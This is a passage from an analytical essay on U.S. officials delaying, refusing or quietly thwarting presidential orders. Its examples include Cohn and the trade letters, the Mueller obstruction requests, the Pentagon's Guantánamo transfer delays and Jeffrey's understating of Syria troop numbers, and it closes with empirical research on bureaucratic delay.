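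On 5 September Trump had a draft KORUS letter in his hand. "We need to do it today," he said. Several aides tried to stop him, and Steven Mnuchin, the treasury secretary, succeeded. Mnuchin told him that withdrawing would anger free-trade Republicans in Congress, whose votes he needed for his tax cuts. Trump agreed to wait until the tax bill had passed.

Press accounts of the book do not make clear whether Cohn took his copy before or after this conversation, but the theft looks unimportant either way. If he took it before, Trump had another copy by 5 September, and if he took it afterwards, Mnuchin had already given Trump a reason to wait. At most, the theft may have kept Trump from signing the letter on a particularly bad afternoon. That would have helped, because the harm to the alliance that aides feared would have started when the letter arrived. Mnuchin's argument, by contrast, held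 Trump off for more than three months.

Neither explains why Trump still did not withdraw after Congress passed the tax bill that December. By then he was getting something he wanted, because negotiations over NAFTA had begun in August and South Korea had agreed in October to discuss changes to KORUS. In September 2018 the administration published the revised terms of KORUS, which most trade experts thought were only minor tweaks. It had reached a deal with Mexico a few days earlier, and later that year the three North American countries signed a replacement for NAFTA, which took effect in 2020. Trump told Woodward in August 2018 that he was making some of the greatest trade deals ever. Bloomberg suggested that Cohn's intervention might have saved both agreements, but the renegotiations are at least as likely to have done so.

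### Was leaving the agreements a rash order?

Trump consistently disliked these agreements. He wrote "TRADE IS BAD" in the margin of a speech in 2017, and he raised the subject repeatedly for months. His trade adviser, Peter Navarro, complained in a memo that Cohn had built a power base of aides who were "fundamentally opposed to the Trump trade agenda". His complaint was reasonable, since Trump had campaigned against these deals and won, and Cohn was unelected.

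Trump was more impulsive about when to send the trade letters than about the policy behind them. When an adviser pointed out a consequence he cared about, such as losing farm votes or a tax bill, he put the letter off. His views on trade did not change, and a few days or weeks later he wanted the letter again.

This makes Cohn's theft hard to defend as a last resort. Petronius had reason to think an honest answer would get him killed, but Cohn could and did object to Trump's face. In one meeting on steel tariffs, he swore at Trump and Navarro and told them to listen. His colleagues' arguments were working, at least for weeks at a time. The steel dispute also shows how little a determined aide could do once Trump had really decided. Trump imposed the tariffs in 2018, and Cohn resigned.

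### What Trump asked for during the Russia investigation

The Russia orders raised a different problem, because anyone who carried one out might have been committing a crime. When Trump took office, the FBI was already investigating Russia's interference in the election and possible links with his campaign. In February 2017 he forced out his national security adviser, Michael Flynn, who had lied about his conversations with the Russian ambassador. On 2 March Jeff Sessions, the attorney general, withdrew from supervising the investigation because he had worked on the campaign. Trump fired the FBI director, James Comey, on 9 May. Eight days later Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, appointed Mueller.

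The second volume of Mueller's report examines whether Trump obstructed justice. It is better evidence than any memoir about Nixon because investigators had telephone records, memos that Comey began writing shortly after his meetings with Trump, and notes from the White House counsel's office. But the witnesses had an even stronger motive than memoirists to describe themselves as unwilling, and Mueller was interested only in orders related to the investigation.

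The table below covers the requests in the executive summary, reprinted in Lawfare's *Full Text of the Mueller Report's Executive Summaries*. It adds details and some smaller requests from Mueller's account of the months up to June 2017, but is not exhaustive. A request that Trump repeated to the same person counts once. The table leaves out requests that called for no particular action, such as his telling Comey over dinner, "I need loyalty." *Refused* includes arguing against a request and then not carrying it out.

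| Date | Who received it | What Trump wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Feb 2017 | Chris Christie, governor of New Jersey | Tell Comey he was "part of the team" | Slow-walked: he never meant to call |
| 14 Feb | Comey | Let the investigation of Flynn go | Slow-walked: he praised Flynn and promised nothing |
| 23 Feb | K.T. McFarland, Flynn's deputy | Write that Trump had not told Flynn to discuss sanctions with Russia | Refused |
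| Late Feb | Reince Priebus, chief of staff | Tell Flynn that Trump still cared about him | Done |
| 2 Mar | Don McGahn, White House counsel | Persuade Sessions not to withdraw | Done, without success |
| Mar to Dec | Sessions | Take the investigation back | Refused |
| 21 Mar, 11 Apr | McGahn | Get the Justice Department to clear up whether Trump was under investigation | Passed on; no statement followed |
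| 22 Mar | Daniel Coats and Mike Pompeo, intelligence chiefs | Say publicly that he had no link to Russia | Refused |
| 26 Mar | Michael Rogers, head of the National Security Agency | Refute news stories linking him to Russia | Refused |
| 30 Mar, 11 Apr | Comey | Announce that Trump was not under investigation | Passed on; no statement followed |
| About 1 Apr | McFarland | Tell Flynn to stay strong | Not stated |
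| 5 to 9 May | Stephen Miller, adviser | Draft the letter firing Comey | Done |
| 8 May | Rosenstein | Write a memo on removing Comey | Done |
| 8 May | Rosenstein | Mention Russia in the memo | Refused |
| 9 May | Press staff | Defend the firing | Done |
| 9 May | Rosenstein | Hold a press conference about it | Refused |
| 17 May | Sessions | Resign | Done, but Trump kept him |
| June | McGahn | Have Mueller removed | Slow-walked |
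| 19 June, 19 July | Corey Lewandowski, former campaign manager | Tell Sessions to limit Mueller to future elections | Slow-walked |
| July | Priebus | Make Sessions resign | Refused |
| Summer | Several aides | Keep quiet about emails that set up a campaign meeting with a Russian lawyer | Done, until the emails came out |
| October | Sessions | Look at investigating Hillary Clinton | Not stated |
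| Early 2018 | White House officials | Tell McGahn to deny the order to remove Mueller | Passed on |
| Early 2018 | McGahn | Deny it | Refused |

The people who received these 24 requests refused eight, carried out seven, slow-walked four and passed three on to somebody else. None of the three passed on got Trump what he wanted. The outcome of the remaining two requests is unclear. Splitting or merging a few rows would change the totals slightly.

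Mueller concluded that Trump's efforts "were mostly unsuccessful", "largely because the persons who surrounded the President declined to carry out orders" or go along with his requests. AP's *Trump tried to choke Russia probe, oust Mueller, report says* (2019) quoted this on the day of publication. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Mueller* said instead that aides had saved Trump mainly by ignoring his demands. By this count, though, they openly refused twice as often as they ignored or stalled. It helped Coats and Sessions that they could cite a job description or a rule. Coats said his role did not include public statements about the investigation, and Sessions told Trump that the rules had left him no choice.

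Anchorage Daily News' *President was protected by aides' refusal to carry out orders* (2019) reported, by contrast, that Trump's advisers rarely challenged him and often did his bidding. The seven requests that aides completed support this, although most were less serious than the ones they refused. Aides drafted the letter firing Comey and defended the firing to the press. Sanders told reporters that countless FBI employees had lost confidence in Comey, but later admitted to Mueller's team that this was a "slip of the tongue".

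Trump was not always clearly giving an order. Coats told Mueller's investigators that the president had never asked him to speak to Comey about the investigation, but several of Coats's staff remembered him saying, straight after the meeting, that Trump had asked him to do so. One recalled Coats describing Trump's words as "somewhere between musing about hating the investigation" and wanting Coats to stop it. Rogers did not take what Trump said to him as an order, but his deputy wrote a memo about the conversation, which both men signed and locked in a safe.

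### McGahn and the order to remove Mueller

On 14 June 2017 the *Washington Post* reported that Mueller was investigating Trump for obstruction. Three days later, Trump called McGahn at home. McGahn remembered two calls in which Trump told him to get Rosenstein to remove Mueller because of conflicts of interest, which McGahn and other advisers considered "silly". Phone records show only one call that day, and McGahn accepted that the other might have been on the 14th. In the first call, McGahn said he would see what he could do. In the second, Trump told him, "Mueller has to go," and "Call me back when you do it." McGahn was worn down and wanted to get off the phone, so he let Trump believe he would call Rosenstein.

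McGahn was thinking of the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when Nixon ordered the firing of the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than do it, and Robert Bork, the next in line, fired the prosecutor. McGahn admired Bork's later career as a judge but did not want to become what he called "Saturday Night Massacre Bork". He prepared to resign and drove to the White House to pack his belongings. He told Priebus that Trump had asked him to "do crazy shit", without saying what. Priebus and Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist, talked him out of leaving, and he returned to work on Monday.

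When McGahn next saw Trump, the president did not ask whether he had made the call, and the order lapsed. Christie recalled that Trump asked him around this time about firing Mueller. Christie advised against it because Trump had no real grounds and would lose the support of Republicans in Congress. Phone records suggest they spoke in early or mid July. If so, Trump was still considering firing Mueller after he stopped pressing McGahn, and Christie's open advice may have mattered as much as McGahn's silence.

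Trump later said that he had only wanted McGahn to raise the conflicts with the Justice Department. Mueller did not believe this, partly because Trump's personal lawyer had already raised them with the special counsel's office, which had passed them on to Rosenstein's office. McGahn had also packed up his office, which would have been an unusual response to a request to pass on a routine complaint. Mueller thought McGahn was a credible witness with no motive to lie, and McGahn had at first been reluctant to describe the episode. But McGahn had a self-interested motive for refusing to make the call, which could have made him a suspect in the investigation.

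Two days after that Saturday, Trump tried to bypass his staff. He dictated a message to Lewandowski, who held no government post, for delivery to Sessions. Sessions was to announce that the investigation was unfair and that he would let Mueller look only into future elections. A month later Trump asked what had happened to the message, and Lewandowski said he would deliver it soon. He then handed it to Rick Dearborn, a White House official, who was uncomfortable with the task and did not deliver it.

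Nixon had found Colson, who would do what Haldeman would not. Trump bypassed his counsel and turned to two other people, but they did not want to be involved either. They may have been more scrupulous than Colson, but they also knew that a prosecutor was already investigating. The White House aides who planned a burglary at the Brookings Institution in 1971 faced no such investigation.

### McGahn's attempt to slow the firing of Comey

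McGahn also tried to delay an order in May, before Mueller's appointment, and that attempt may have made things worse. On the morning of 8 May, Trump read his advisers a letter firing Comey and told them not to talk him out of it. To slow things down, McGahn said that Justice Department leaders were already discussing Comey's position and suggested that White House lawyers talk to Sessions and Rosenstein first. This delay finally gave someone a real chance to object.

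Neither Attorney General Jeff Sessions nor his deputy, Rod Rosenstein, objected to Trump's plan to fire FBI Director James Comey. Both disliked the way Comey had done his job, and Rosenstein agreed to put his criticisms in writing. Trump fired Comey the next day. The White House announced that he had acted on the Justice Department's recommendation, though he had decided before hearing it. Rosenstein refused to support what he called a "false story", and two days after the firing Trump said on television that he would have fired Comey whatever the department recommended.

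The delay lasted about a day and gave Trump a more respectable reason for firing Comey, which he had already decided to do. Trump could fire Comey with only a letter, but McGahn understood that removing Mueller would require Rosenstein to act. That difference probably does more than McGahn's actions to explain why Trump fired Comey but not Mueller.

### The anonymous essay

On 5 September 2018, the day after the first excerpts from *Fear* appeared, the *New York Times* published an essay by an unnamed senior official. He claimed that some of Trump's closest advisers were secretly working against his "more misguided impulses until he is out of office". Its author was Miles Taylor, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, who identified himself in October 2020.

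Taylor offered the essay as reassurance that there were "adults in the room." It is weak evidence about delay because he did not list orders that anyone could check. In his clearest example, he said Trump's team had pushed the president to expel more Russian spies than he wanted to after the poisoning of a former Russian agent in Britain. In that case officials were pressing a reluctant president to act, not delaying his orders.

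Trump asked on Twitter whether the essay was treason, and Sanders called its author a coward who should resign. Many of Trump's opponents also criticized the essay. Barack Obama said in a speech two days later that officials who secretly failed to follow the president's orders were not a proper check on him, because nobody had elected them and they answered to no one. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that officials who thought Trump unable to do his job should use the Twenty-fifth Amendment, which lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unfit. David Frum, a former speechwriter for George W. Bush and a critic of Trump, warned in *The Atlantic* that the essay would feed the president's paranoia and make him more reckless.

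Frum's objection is practical and would apply even if Taylor's colleagues had been right about every order they delayed. Haldeman had at least told Nixon which orders he was holding. Taylor told Trump only that people around him were working against him, without naming them or the orders. Trump could not use that to reconsider any decision, but it gave him a reason to distrust everyone who worked for him. In April 2025, back in office, he ordered an investigation of Taylor.

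## Guantánamo and Syria: defence officials and presidents' policies

During the 2008 election campaign, Barack Obama promised to close the prison for terrorism suspects at Guantánamo Bay, an American naval base in Cuba. His opponent, John McCain, made the same promise, according to Prospect's *Why hasn’t Obama closed Guantánamo?*. Obama signed the order two days after taking office and was still moving prisoners out on his last full day as president, so officials who delayed it could not have been waiting for him to calm down. Donald Trump also persisted in trying to bring American troops home from Syria, though he tended to announce withdrawals without warning.

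### What Congress blocked and what the Pentagon delayed

In *Executive Order 13492* (2009), Obama gave the government a year to close the prison, which then held 242 men. He told the defense secretary and other officials to work promptly on moving out everyone who could go. According to *Special Report* (2015), a Reuters investigation by Charles Levinson and David Rohde, a task force that included the Pentagon had unanimously judged by early 2010 that 156 of the men could go to other countries. For the other 86, Obama needed courts or prison cells elsewhere, which in practice meant in the United States.

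According to the Hudson Institute's *Why Hasn’t Obama Closed Gitmo?*, 174 prisoners remained when Congress used the 2011 defence bill to ban spending on bringing any of them into the United States. Obama's own party still held both houses at the time. Congress renewed the ban every year, so even a willing Pentagon could not have emptied the prison after that. Officials' delay mattered only for the men whom the task force, or the review boards that followed it, had approved for transfer abroad.

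The 2011 law also made those transfers harder by requiring the defense secretary to certify to Congress that the receiving country would take effective steps to stop the prisoner from threatening the United States. Savage, in *Power Wars Document*, a commentary on a White House memo that he published, argues that this made the secretary personally accountable if a former prisoner turned to terrorism. Congress relaxed the rules for 2014 and tightened them again in November 2015, which allows a rough test of their effect.

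| Period | Prisoners at start and end | What the defense secretary had to do before a transfer abroad |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 to late 2010 | 242 to 174 | No personal certification |
| 2011 to 2013 | 174 to 155 | Certify that the receiving country met strict conditions |
| 2014 and 2015 | 155 to 107 | Decide that the transfer served national security and that safeguards would substantially reduce the risk |
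| 2016 to January 2017 | 107 to 41 | Certify again, with no power to waive conditions |

Two of these figures are calculated. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, counted 122 prisoners in February 2015, and adding the 33 who had left since the start of 2014 gives 155 for the start of that period. In December 2016 Obama planned to transfer 18 of the remaining 59, according to The Morning News' *Eric Holder defines what it takes to be a hero* (2016). The Pentagon announced the last four transfers on 19 January 2017, according to JURIST's *Four Guantanamo detainees transferred on Obama’s final day in office* (2017). Those transfers left 41 prisoners.

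The law clearly affected how many detainees left Guantánamo. McKeon testified in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Guantanamo Detention Facility and the Future of U.S. Detention Policy* (2015) that under the strict rules of 2012 and 2013, they left only through court orders, plea agreements and a few waivers. But the Congressional Research Service's *Wartime Detention Provisions in Recent Defense Authorization Legislation* (2016) calls it "unclear" how far the restrictions caused the slowdown.

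McKeon's figures suggest that the law was not the only cause. Only six men left in the first ten months of 2014, after Congress had relaxed the rules, and five of them were Taliban prisoners whom Obama exchanged for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl. Then 27 left in about three months. The number of prisoners fell fastest in 2016, when the certificates were required again. The comparison is rough because transfers take months to negotiate, review boards cleared more men during 2016, and the new certificate was somewhat easier to sign than the 2011 version. Still, the defense secretary's willingness seems to have made a large difference.

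In the spring of 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, was stalling on prisoner releases, according to Savage. In May the national security adviser, Susan Rice, sent him a memo on Obama's behalf, instructing him to interpret his legal duties in a way that would let more prisoners go. Former officials told Reuters that Hagel's slowness was one reason Obama replaced him. In September 2015 Obama rebuked the next secretary, Ashton Carter, in a private meeting, after which the Pentagon became more cooperative.

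Hagel's reluctance is not a clear case of slow-walking. Congress had given him the decision by law, so when he hesitated to sign, he was partly doing what lawmakers wanted. He was also open about his hesitation, so Obama could argue with him or replace him.

### Tariq Ba Odah's medical file

The law does not explain what happened to Tariq Ba Odah, a Yemeni prisoner who had been on hunger strike since 2007. The government had approved him for transfer in 2009, according to MPR News' *After 9 detainees transferred from Guantanamo, the number held there drops* (2016). By 2015 his weight had fallen from 148 pounds to 74.

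In September 2015 the State Department invited officials from a foreign country, which Reuters did not name, to visit Guantánamo and consider taking the detainee Ba Odah. They first asked for his medical records to be sure they could care for him. The Pentagon refused for six weeks, citing patient privacy, and the delegation cancelled its visit. After the administration promised to hand over the records, the delegation came and seemed ready to take him, but the Pentagon again withheld the full file. Several members of the National Security Council demanded it without success, and Ba Odah was still at Guantánamo at the end of December.

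His lawyer, Omar Farah, said Ba Odah had given full, informed consent to the release of his records, and called the privacy argument "a shameless, transparent excuse". That seems the most likely explanation, because Ba Odah wanted the doctor to see the file and withholding it protected nobody's privacy.

Ba Odah left on 16 April 2016, when the Pentagon sent him and eight other Yemenis to Saudi Arabia. The medical file therefore delayed his release by perhaps half a year of the more than six years he waited. Obama had suspended transfers to Yemen until 2013, and Congress's strict rules covered some of the same period. PBS's *U.S. sends nine Yemeni prisoners to Saudi Arabia from Guantanamo* (2016) reports that talks with Saudi Arabia had begun under George W. Bush. But half a year is a long time for a man who, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Hunger Striker Whose Weight Dropped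 to 74 lbs Released From Guantánamo* (2016), was at 56 percent of his ideal weight.

### Blurred videos and the wrong Afghans

The Pentagon gave a legal or practical reason for almost every obstacle that Reuters described. In early 2014 Kazakhstan offered to take up to eight prisoners and asked for three days at Guantánamo to film interviews that its psychologists would study for signs of lying. The Pentagon offered one day, with an hour for each prisoner. It banned filming, saying that the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners of war from "public curiosity", although other delegations had routinely filmed their interviews. The Kazakhs cancelled the visit.

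After the White House intervened, the Pentagon agreed to film the interviews itself and send copies. Six weeks later it had sent nothing. When the White House ordered it to hand over the videos, the Pentagon did so, but with a secrecy marking that made it illegal to show them to a foreign country. When the Kazakhs received the videos, they looked as though they had been filmed through dimpled glass. The White House stepped in again, and in December 2014, nearly a year after the offer, five prisoners went to Kazakhstan.

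Four Afghans waited longer. The State Department proposed sending them home in the summer of 2013, and its officials thought one of them was almost certainly innocent. At a meeting, a mid-level Pentagon official said the transfer "might be the president's priority, but it's not the Pentagon's priority". The men were about to leave in the spring of 2014 when General Joseph Dunford, the American commander in Afghanistan, warned that releasing them would endanger his troops. His memo cited intelligence about a different, more senior group of Afghans. The State Department pointed this out, but the men did not go home until 20 December. An honest mistake would explain the memo, but not the further months of delay.

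James Dobbins, then the State Department's envoy for Afghanistan and Pakistan, blamed the Pentagon for four extra years of imprisonment. The strict law covered much of that period, so the delay traceable to particular Pentagon decisions is closer to a year and a half. Dobbins compared negotiating with the Pentagon to "punching a pillow", because its officials came to meetings, made no counter-argument he could answer, and then did nothing.

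### The Pentagon's reasons, and what Obama knew

Most of Reuters' sources were unnamed administration officials who had been arguing with the Pentagon and had an interest in blaming it for a promise that Obama was about to break. The Pentagon denied slowing transfers on purpose and said that no foreign government had ever told it that talks had collapsed for lack of information or access. General John Kelly, whose command included Guantánamo and who later became Trump's chief of staff, denied limiting foreign visits. Even the White House denied any discord. But Dobbins spoke on the record, and Rice's memo shows that the White House was pressing the Pentagon to move faster. Just Security, a website on national security law, summarises a *New Yorker* article that found years of similar obstacles, mostly the work of career officials who opposed Obama's goal.

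Those officials had serious reasons for opposing it. David Sedney, a former Pentagon official, said 30 to 50 percent of the roughly 200 Afghans whom the Bush administration sent home had rejoined the fight. One of them, Abdul Qayum Zakir, had hidden his identity from interrogators and became the Taliban's top military commander. Hagel pointed out that the military had suffered most of the casualties. William Lietzau, who handled detainee policy at the Pentagon until 2013, said the receiving countries often could not promise to monitor the men.

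By July 2014 the government had confirmed that 19 percent of the prisoners released before Obama took office had returned to fighting, compared with 6 of the 88 released since. McKeon credited more careful reviews, although the later group had also had less time to return. Even so, the reviews made releases safer, while withholding a medical file or blurring a video only made it harder for another government to judge the man it was taking in.

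The main argument against the officials is that voters had chosen the policy, since both main candidates in 2008 had promised to close the prison. An editorial reposted on the military networking site RallyPoint was titled *The Pentagon’s Insubordination on Guantánamo*. The voters' choice is a good argument against an official who delayed a file after the president had decided and the official's own department had agreed that the prisoner could leave, but a weaker one against Congress, whose members were also elected.

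There is no evidence that the Pentagon's delays prevented an attack. None of the four Afghans had returned to fighting a year after their release, according to American intelligence officials. But the delays kept prisoners in detention for months or years longer and used up some of Obama's limited time in office. In February 2015 the prison still held 54 men whom the government had approved for transfer.

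Obama could see that officials were taking more time, though they may have misled him about why they needed it. His staff intervened repeatedly, and he complained to Carter in person. He got his way for many individual prisoners, so those delays were *overridden*. The order to close the prison *lapsed* when he left office with 41 men still there, mainly because Congress would not let him move the last of them to the United States.

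### Trump's two orders to leave Syria

In December 2018 Trump told Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, that he would withdraw the more than 2,000 American troops in Syria. They were there to fight the Islamic State, or ISIS, alongside the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led militia whose fighters Turkey regarded as terrorists. American officials announced the withdrawal on 19 December, and the International Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, reported that the news surprised almost everyone except Erdoğan.

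Jim Mattis, the defense secretary, resigned the next day. Brett McGurk, the envoy to the international coalition against ISIS, then resigned too. James Jeffrey, Trump's special representative for Syria, also took over McGurk's job. Jeffrey was a retired ambassador who had warned in 2016, along with more than 50 other former national security officials, that Trump would be a reckless president.

Trump soon agreed to leave about 200 troops in the northeast. Jeffrey told Al-Monitor that opposition from European allies had changed Trump's mind (Szuba, 2020, *Outgoing Syria envoy reflects on Turkey, the Kurds*). In an earlier interview he gave his own side more credit, saying that officials came up with "five better arguments for why we needed to stay". In both accounts, people disagreed with Trump openly and he reconsidered.

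He repeated the order in October 2019, as Turkish forces gathered on the border. After another call with Erdoğan, which Jeffrey had helped to arrange, Turkey invaded northeastern Syria. Hundreds of people died and as many as 300,000 fled, most of them Kurds. Trump's advisers again persuaded him to leave some troops, this time to secure oil fields held by the Kurdish-led forces.

### Shell games over troop numbers

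Jeffrey gave his earlier interview in November 2020, just after Trump lost the election. According to Defense One's *Outgoing Syria Envoy Admits Hiding US Troop Numbers; Praises Trump’s Mideast Record* (2020), he said his team was "always playing shell games" to keep its leaders from having a clear idea of how many troops were in Syria. The real number in the northeast, he said, was "a lot more than" 200.

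| When | What Trump had agreed to or announced | What others said was there |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | None, after a full withdrawal | More than 2,000 before the order |
| Early 2019 | About 200 | "A lot more", according to Jeffrey |
| After October 2019 | 200 to 400, in varying reports | About 900 in late 2020, according to unnamed officials |

The Pentagon kept the exact number secret. EA WorldView, a news and analysis site, put the late-2020 total at about 1,000 but said only half were working with the Kurdish-led forces. If so, the number in the northeast may have been only slightly above the limit of 400, and much of the gap depended on which soldiers one counted. Jeffrey made a similar point to Szuba, asking whether the total should include allied troops whose governments did not want to be identified, the garrison at al-Tanf in the south, or an armoured unit that kept moving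 in and out.

Jeffrey's admission is better evidence than most stories about delay, because he made it on the record and it reflected badly on him. But he was a diplomat talking about soldiers he did not command, and he produced no documents. He also softened it within weeks. "We didn't try to deceive him," he told Szuba, saying that the State Department had never given Trump any troop numbers because that was not its job. Trump kept giving figures in public that were far too low, so Jeffrey and his colleagues had to "dodge around" the subject with reporters and Congress.

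The two interviews are compatible if Trump believed the low figures and nobody corrected him. That would be covert stalling, and it would have worked without anyone lying to him. Or Trump may have known the real number and preferred to give a smaller one, since he had told voters he was ending the war. Jeffrey's remarks don't establish what the Pentagon, which was responsible for counting the troops, told the president.

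Congress was in a worse position. Jeffrey said officials avoided giving lawmakers a straight answer, so lawmakers, who could have objected on voters' behalf, did not have the number either.

### Why officials wanted to stay

Under a plan drawn up with Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, American troops were to stay until Syria held UN-backed elections, keep the Syrian government out of the oil fields and make it harder for Iran to operate in the region. Jeffrey thought this was working so well that he called the mission "the gift that keeps on giving". He said that Trump had ordered a withdrawal three times, one more than the two well-known announcements, and that his team was "a little bit punch drunk on fear" that he would do it again.

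Trump believed ISIS was beaten and kept asking why the troops were still there. Jeffrey thought Iran might have been a persuasive answer, and said Pompeo did raise it with Trump, but the Pentagon told him only that the troops were fighting terrorists, which was what Congress had authorised. So Trump may have been making decisions about a smaller mission than the one his officials were running.

*Deep State Diplomat Lied To Trump About Syria* (2020), in The Federalist, a conservative magazine that supported Trump, accused Jeffrey of repeatedly lying to the administration. The headline overstates what he admitted, but its complaint is fair. Voters had elected a president who was tired of long wars in the Middle East, and Jeffrey himself said that Trump should not be criticised for that. Jeffrey and his colleagues were entitled to argue for staying, and they persuaded Trump, but they were not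 entitled to leave him with the wrong troop count after he had set a limit.

Jeffrey claimed that keeping the troops there stopped Russia and the Syrian government from taking territory and ISIS from recovering. American forces and their Kurdish partners still dominated the northeast when he left. But several hundred more Americans may have been serving in a war zone than the president had approved. The delay may also have made the eventual crisis worse. In December 2018 the International Crisis Group had argued that even a little more time could allow an orderly exit, with the Kurdish-led forces making a deal with the Syrian government. Jeffrey's team instead spent much of 2019 trying to satisfy Turkey with joint border patrols, which would have let the Americans stay. When Turkey invaded, the Kurds had to turn to Russia during the fighting.

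"There was never a Syria withdrawal," Jeffrey told Defense One. Trump twice *withdrew* part of his order to leave Syria by agreeing to keep a small force there. His limit on the size of that force *lapsed*. As far as the public record shows, nobody asked him to raise the limit, and he left office without enforcing it.

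## Does delay stop rash orders or protect officials' own interests?

Jeffrey's account of Syria, like most of the stories so far, comes from a participant who thought his side was right. Researchers have tried to go beyond such accounts by counting regulations, orders and contracts, and by interviewing civil servants who weren't promoting books. They have learned a good deal about when officials slow down, but much less about whether the delay leads leaders to make better decisions.

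### Counting delays

Potter used more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus to test her argument that agencies time their regulations strategically. She used event history analysis, which estimates how likely an event is at each point in time, given that it has not happened yet. Agencies moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were more inclined to disagree with them, and rushed to lock in their rules when the political climate was friendly. Potter also found that the complexity of the rules did not explain the pattern.

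This is good evidence that officials use delay to protect something of their own, in this case their agency's rules. An agency that holds back a draft until an unfriendly president leaves is denying him the chance to stop its work, rather than slow-walking his order, and he can't reconsider a rule he has never seen. Some differences in speed aren't tactical. Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, found that agencies finished important rules sooner when they closely involved a wider range of staff.

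Joshua Kennedy (2014), in *Executive orders are not always effective*, traced executive orders from 1989 to 2011 and counted an agency as responding if it published a final regulation that cited the order as part of its authority. On average, an order had slightly under a 2.5 percent chance of a response. His academic paper on the subject, *"Do This! Do That!" and Nothing Will Happen* (2014), covers ten agencies and takes its title from Truman.

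The 2.5 percent figure makes agencies look far more defiant than they are because, as Kennedy points out, many orders need no regulation, such as those that set up temporary advisory committees. The chance of a response rose to about 8.5 percent when the order named the agency, to about 35 percent when it asked for a formal rule, and to just over 67 percent when it did both. Even among these clearest orders, about a third produced no rule. Kennedy's method cannot distinguish agencies that resisted from those that lacked staff or money, or whose president had lost interest.

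Kennedy found no sign that conservative agencies ignored liberal presidents, or that liberal agencies ignored conservative ones. But an agency was less likely to respond the further its head's views were from the president's. Agencies with a larger share of political appointees also responded less. He suggests that presidents who hire for loyalty may get less competent managers, but he did not test this.

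In *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025) examined 103 orders from 1988 to 2004. Agencies with more structural protection from presidential control were less responsive than others when the White House had drafted an order without their input. They may have been guarding their independence, or orders written without the people who knew the subject may have been worse or harder to carry out.

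Even a published rule does not prove that anyone obeyed the president. The Army kept segregating most of its Black soldiers after it changed its regulations in 1950.

Much of the delay in American government happens before the president signs anything. In *By Executive Order*, Rudalevige (2021) examined more than 500 executive orders since the 1930s, along with more than 200 that officials negotiated but no president issued. Agencies had proposed the vast majority of the orders, and officials across the government had bargained over the wording. Kenneth Mayer, in *The Importance of Studying Things That Don't Happen*, explains that scholars who look only at signed orders miss every case in which somebody objected in time to stop one.

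Those 200 drafts are the closest thing in this research to a list of orders that officials stopped. But many of the ideas came from an agency, and a draft can be dropped for lack of money or interest, so they shouldn't be counted as 200 cases of a president changing his mind. *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, by Thrower, reports that Rudalevige also found preliminary evidence that orders last longer when officials have deliberated over them for longer. If that holds up, it favours taking time. It has little bearing on slow-walking, since these officials argued over the text before there was an order to obey.

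### When officials work for the other party

In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), the economists Spenkuch, Teso and Xu came closest to estimating the cost of unwilling officials. They linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registration records to identify the party of almost two million people. Career civil servants mostly stayed when the presidency changed parties, so at any time many were working for a president of the other party.

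The economists then looked at procurement officers, who buy things for the government and supervise the contractors. Their data covered 1,079,923 contracts and more than 15,000 officers. They compared contracts handled by the same officer, for instance services she bought under Bush and services she bought under Obama. For each contract, they measured the cost overrun, which is the final cost minus the expected cost, divided by the expected cost.

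The average overrun was 18.6 percent. When the president came from the officer's own party, it was about 1.1 percentage points lower, or about 6 percent less than the average. Nearly all of the effect came from contracts worth more than $25,000, where an officer's effort matters more. On a $100,000 contract, this means an average overrun of about $28,000, of which the party mismatch accounts for roughly $1,800. Officers whose party differed from the president's were also more likely to let complex contracts run late. The pattern appeared in both the Bush–Obama and the Obama–Trump changeovers, so it was not particular to one president or party.

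These officers were not necessarily resisting anything. The economists found no sign that agencies gave mismatched officers harder contracts or held back their careers. In surveys, federal employees reported making more effort, and identifying more with their agency's mission, when their party held the White House. The economists call this a "morale effect" and say their evidence for it is only suggestive. If they are right, some of the delay that a president blames on resistance comes from officials who are simply less motivated. That kind of delay could stop a rash order only by accident. It also does little to protect the officials' interests, and taxpayers bear the cost.

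The personnel records left out staff in sensitive departments such as Defense, so the economists could not examine the people who buy for the armed forces.

### Asking the officials

For *The Loyalty Trap*, Jaime Kucinskas (2025) asked civil servants how they had responded to Trump's first administration. She interviewed 77 people, of whom 66 were serving civil servants or contractors and 11 were former employees included for comparison. She told Grossmann (2024), in the podcast interview *How Bureaucrats deal with political chaos above*, that she began by having researchers hand out surveys at two protest marches in Washington in 2017. They collected 391, but only 12 people said they were federal civil servants willing to be interviewed, and seven of those did the interview. She found most of the other interviewees through professional contacts. She went back in 2018 and again in 2019 and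 2020, until the pandemic cut the last round short.

Kucinskas had read that civil servants slow-walk orders, but few of those she interviewed reported it, because it went against a professional culture of serving the government. She classed about a fifth as supportive or indifferent, and about a quarter as critical, resisting or resigning, according to Leiden University's *Interviews with over 100 civil servants under Trump reveal worrying picture* (2025). About half led what she calls "split lives", complying at work and then going to protests, writing a blog or drinking too much wine at home. She counted perhaps five people who resisted openly. One was a lawyer, protected at the time by a more senior Republican appointee, who told appointees that what they wanted was illegal and refused to sign a document that someone had rewritten to say the opposite of what she meant.

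Some of what looked like resistance was ordinary office practice. Officials who could no longer write "climate change" called the same work "environmental mitigation", and some told Kucinskas that they changed their vocabulary with every new administration.

Others did slow down, out of fear. In *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency under Trump* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Kucinskas describes a man working in international affairs, whom she calls Yasin Abadi. His political superiors wanted contradictory things, and he had seen colleagues punished for missteps. He said that helping them sometimes meant "just doing little, quite frankly", and waiting, "because it's safer". He was plainly delaying to protect his own interests, and it is hard to blame him. His delay also gave nobody a chance to reconsider, since he wasn't holding back any particular order. The political scientist Edward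 Page, reviewing the book, quotes its finding that some new initiatives never started because employees were afraid of making mistakes and taking the blame.

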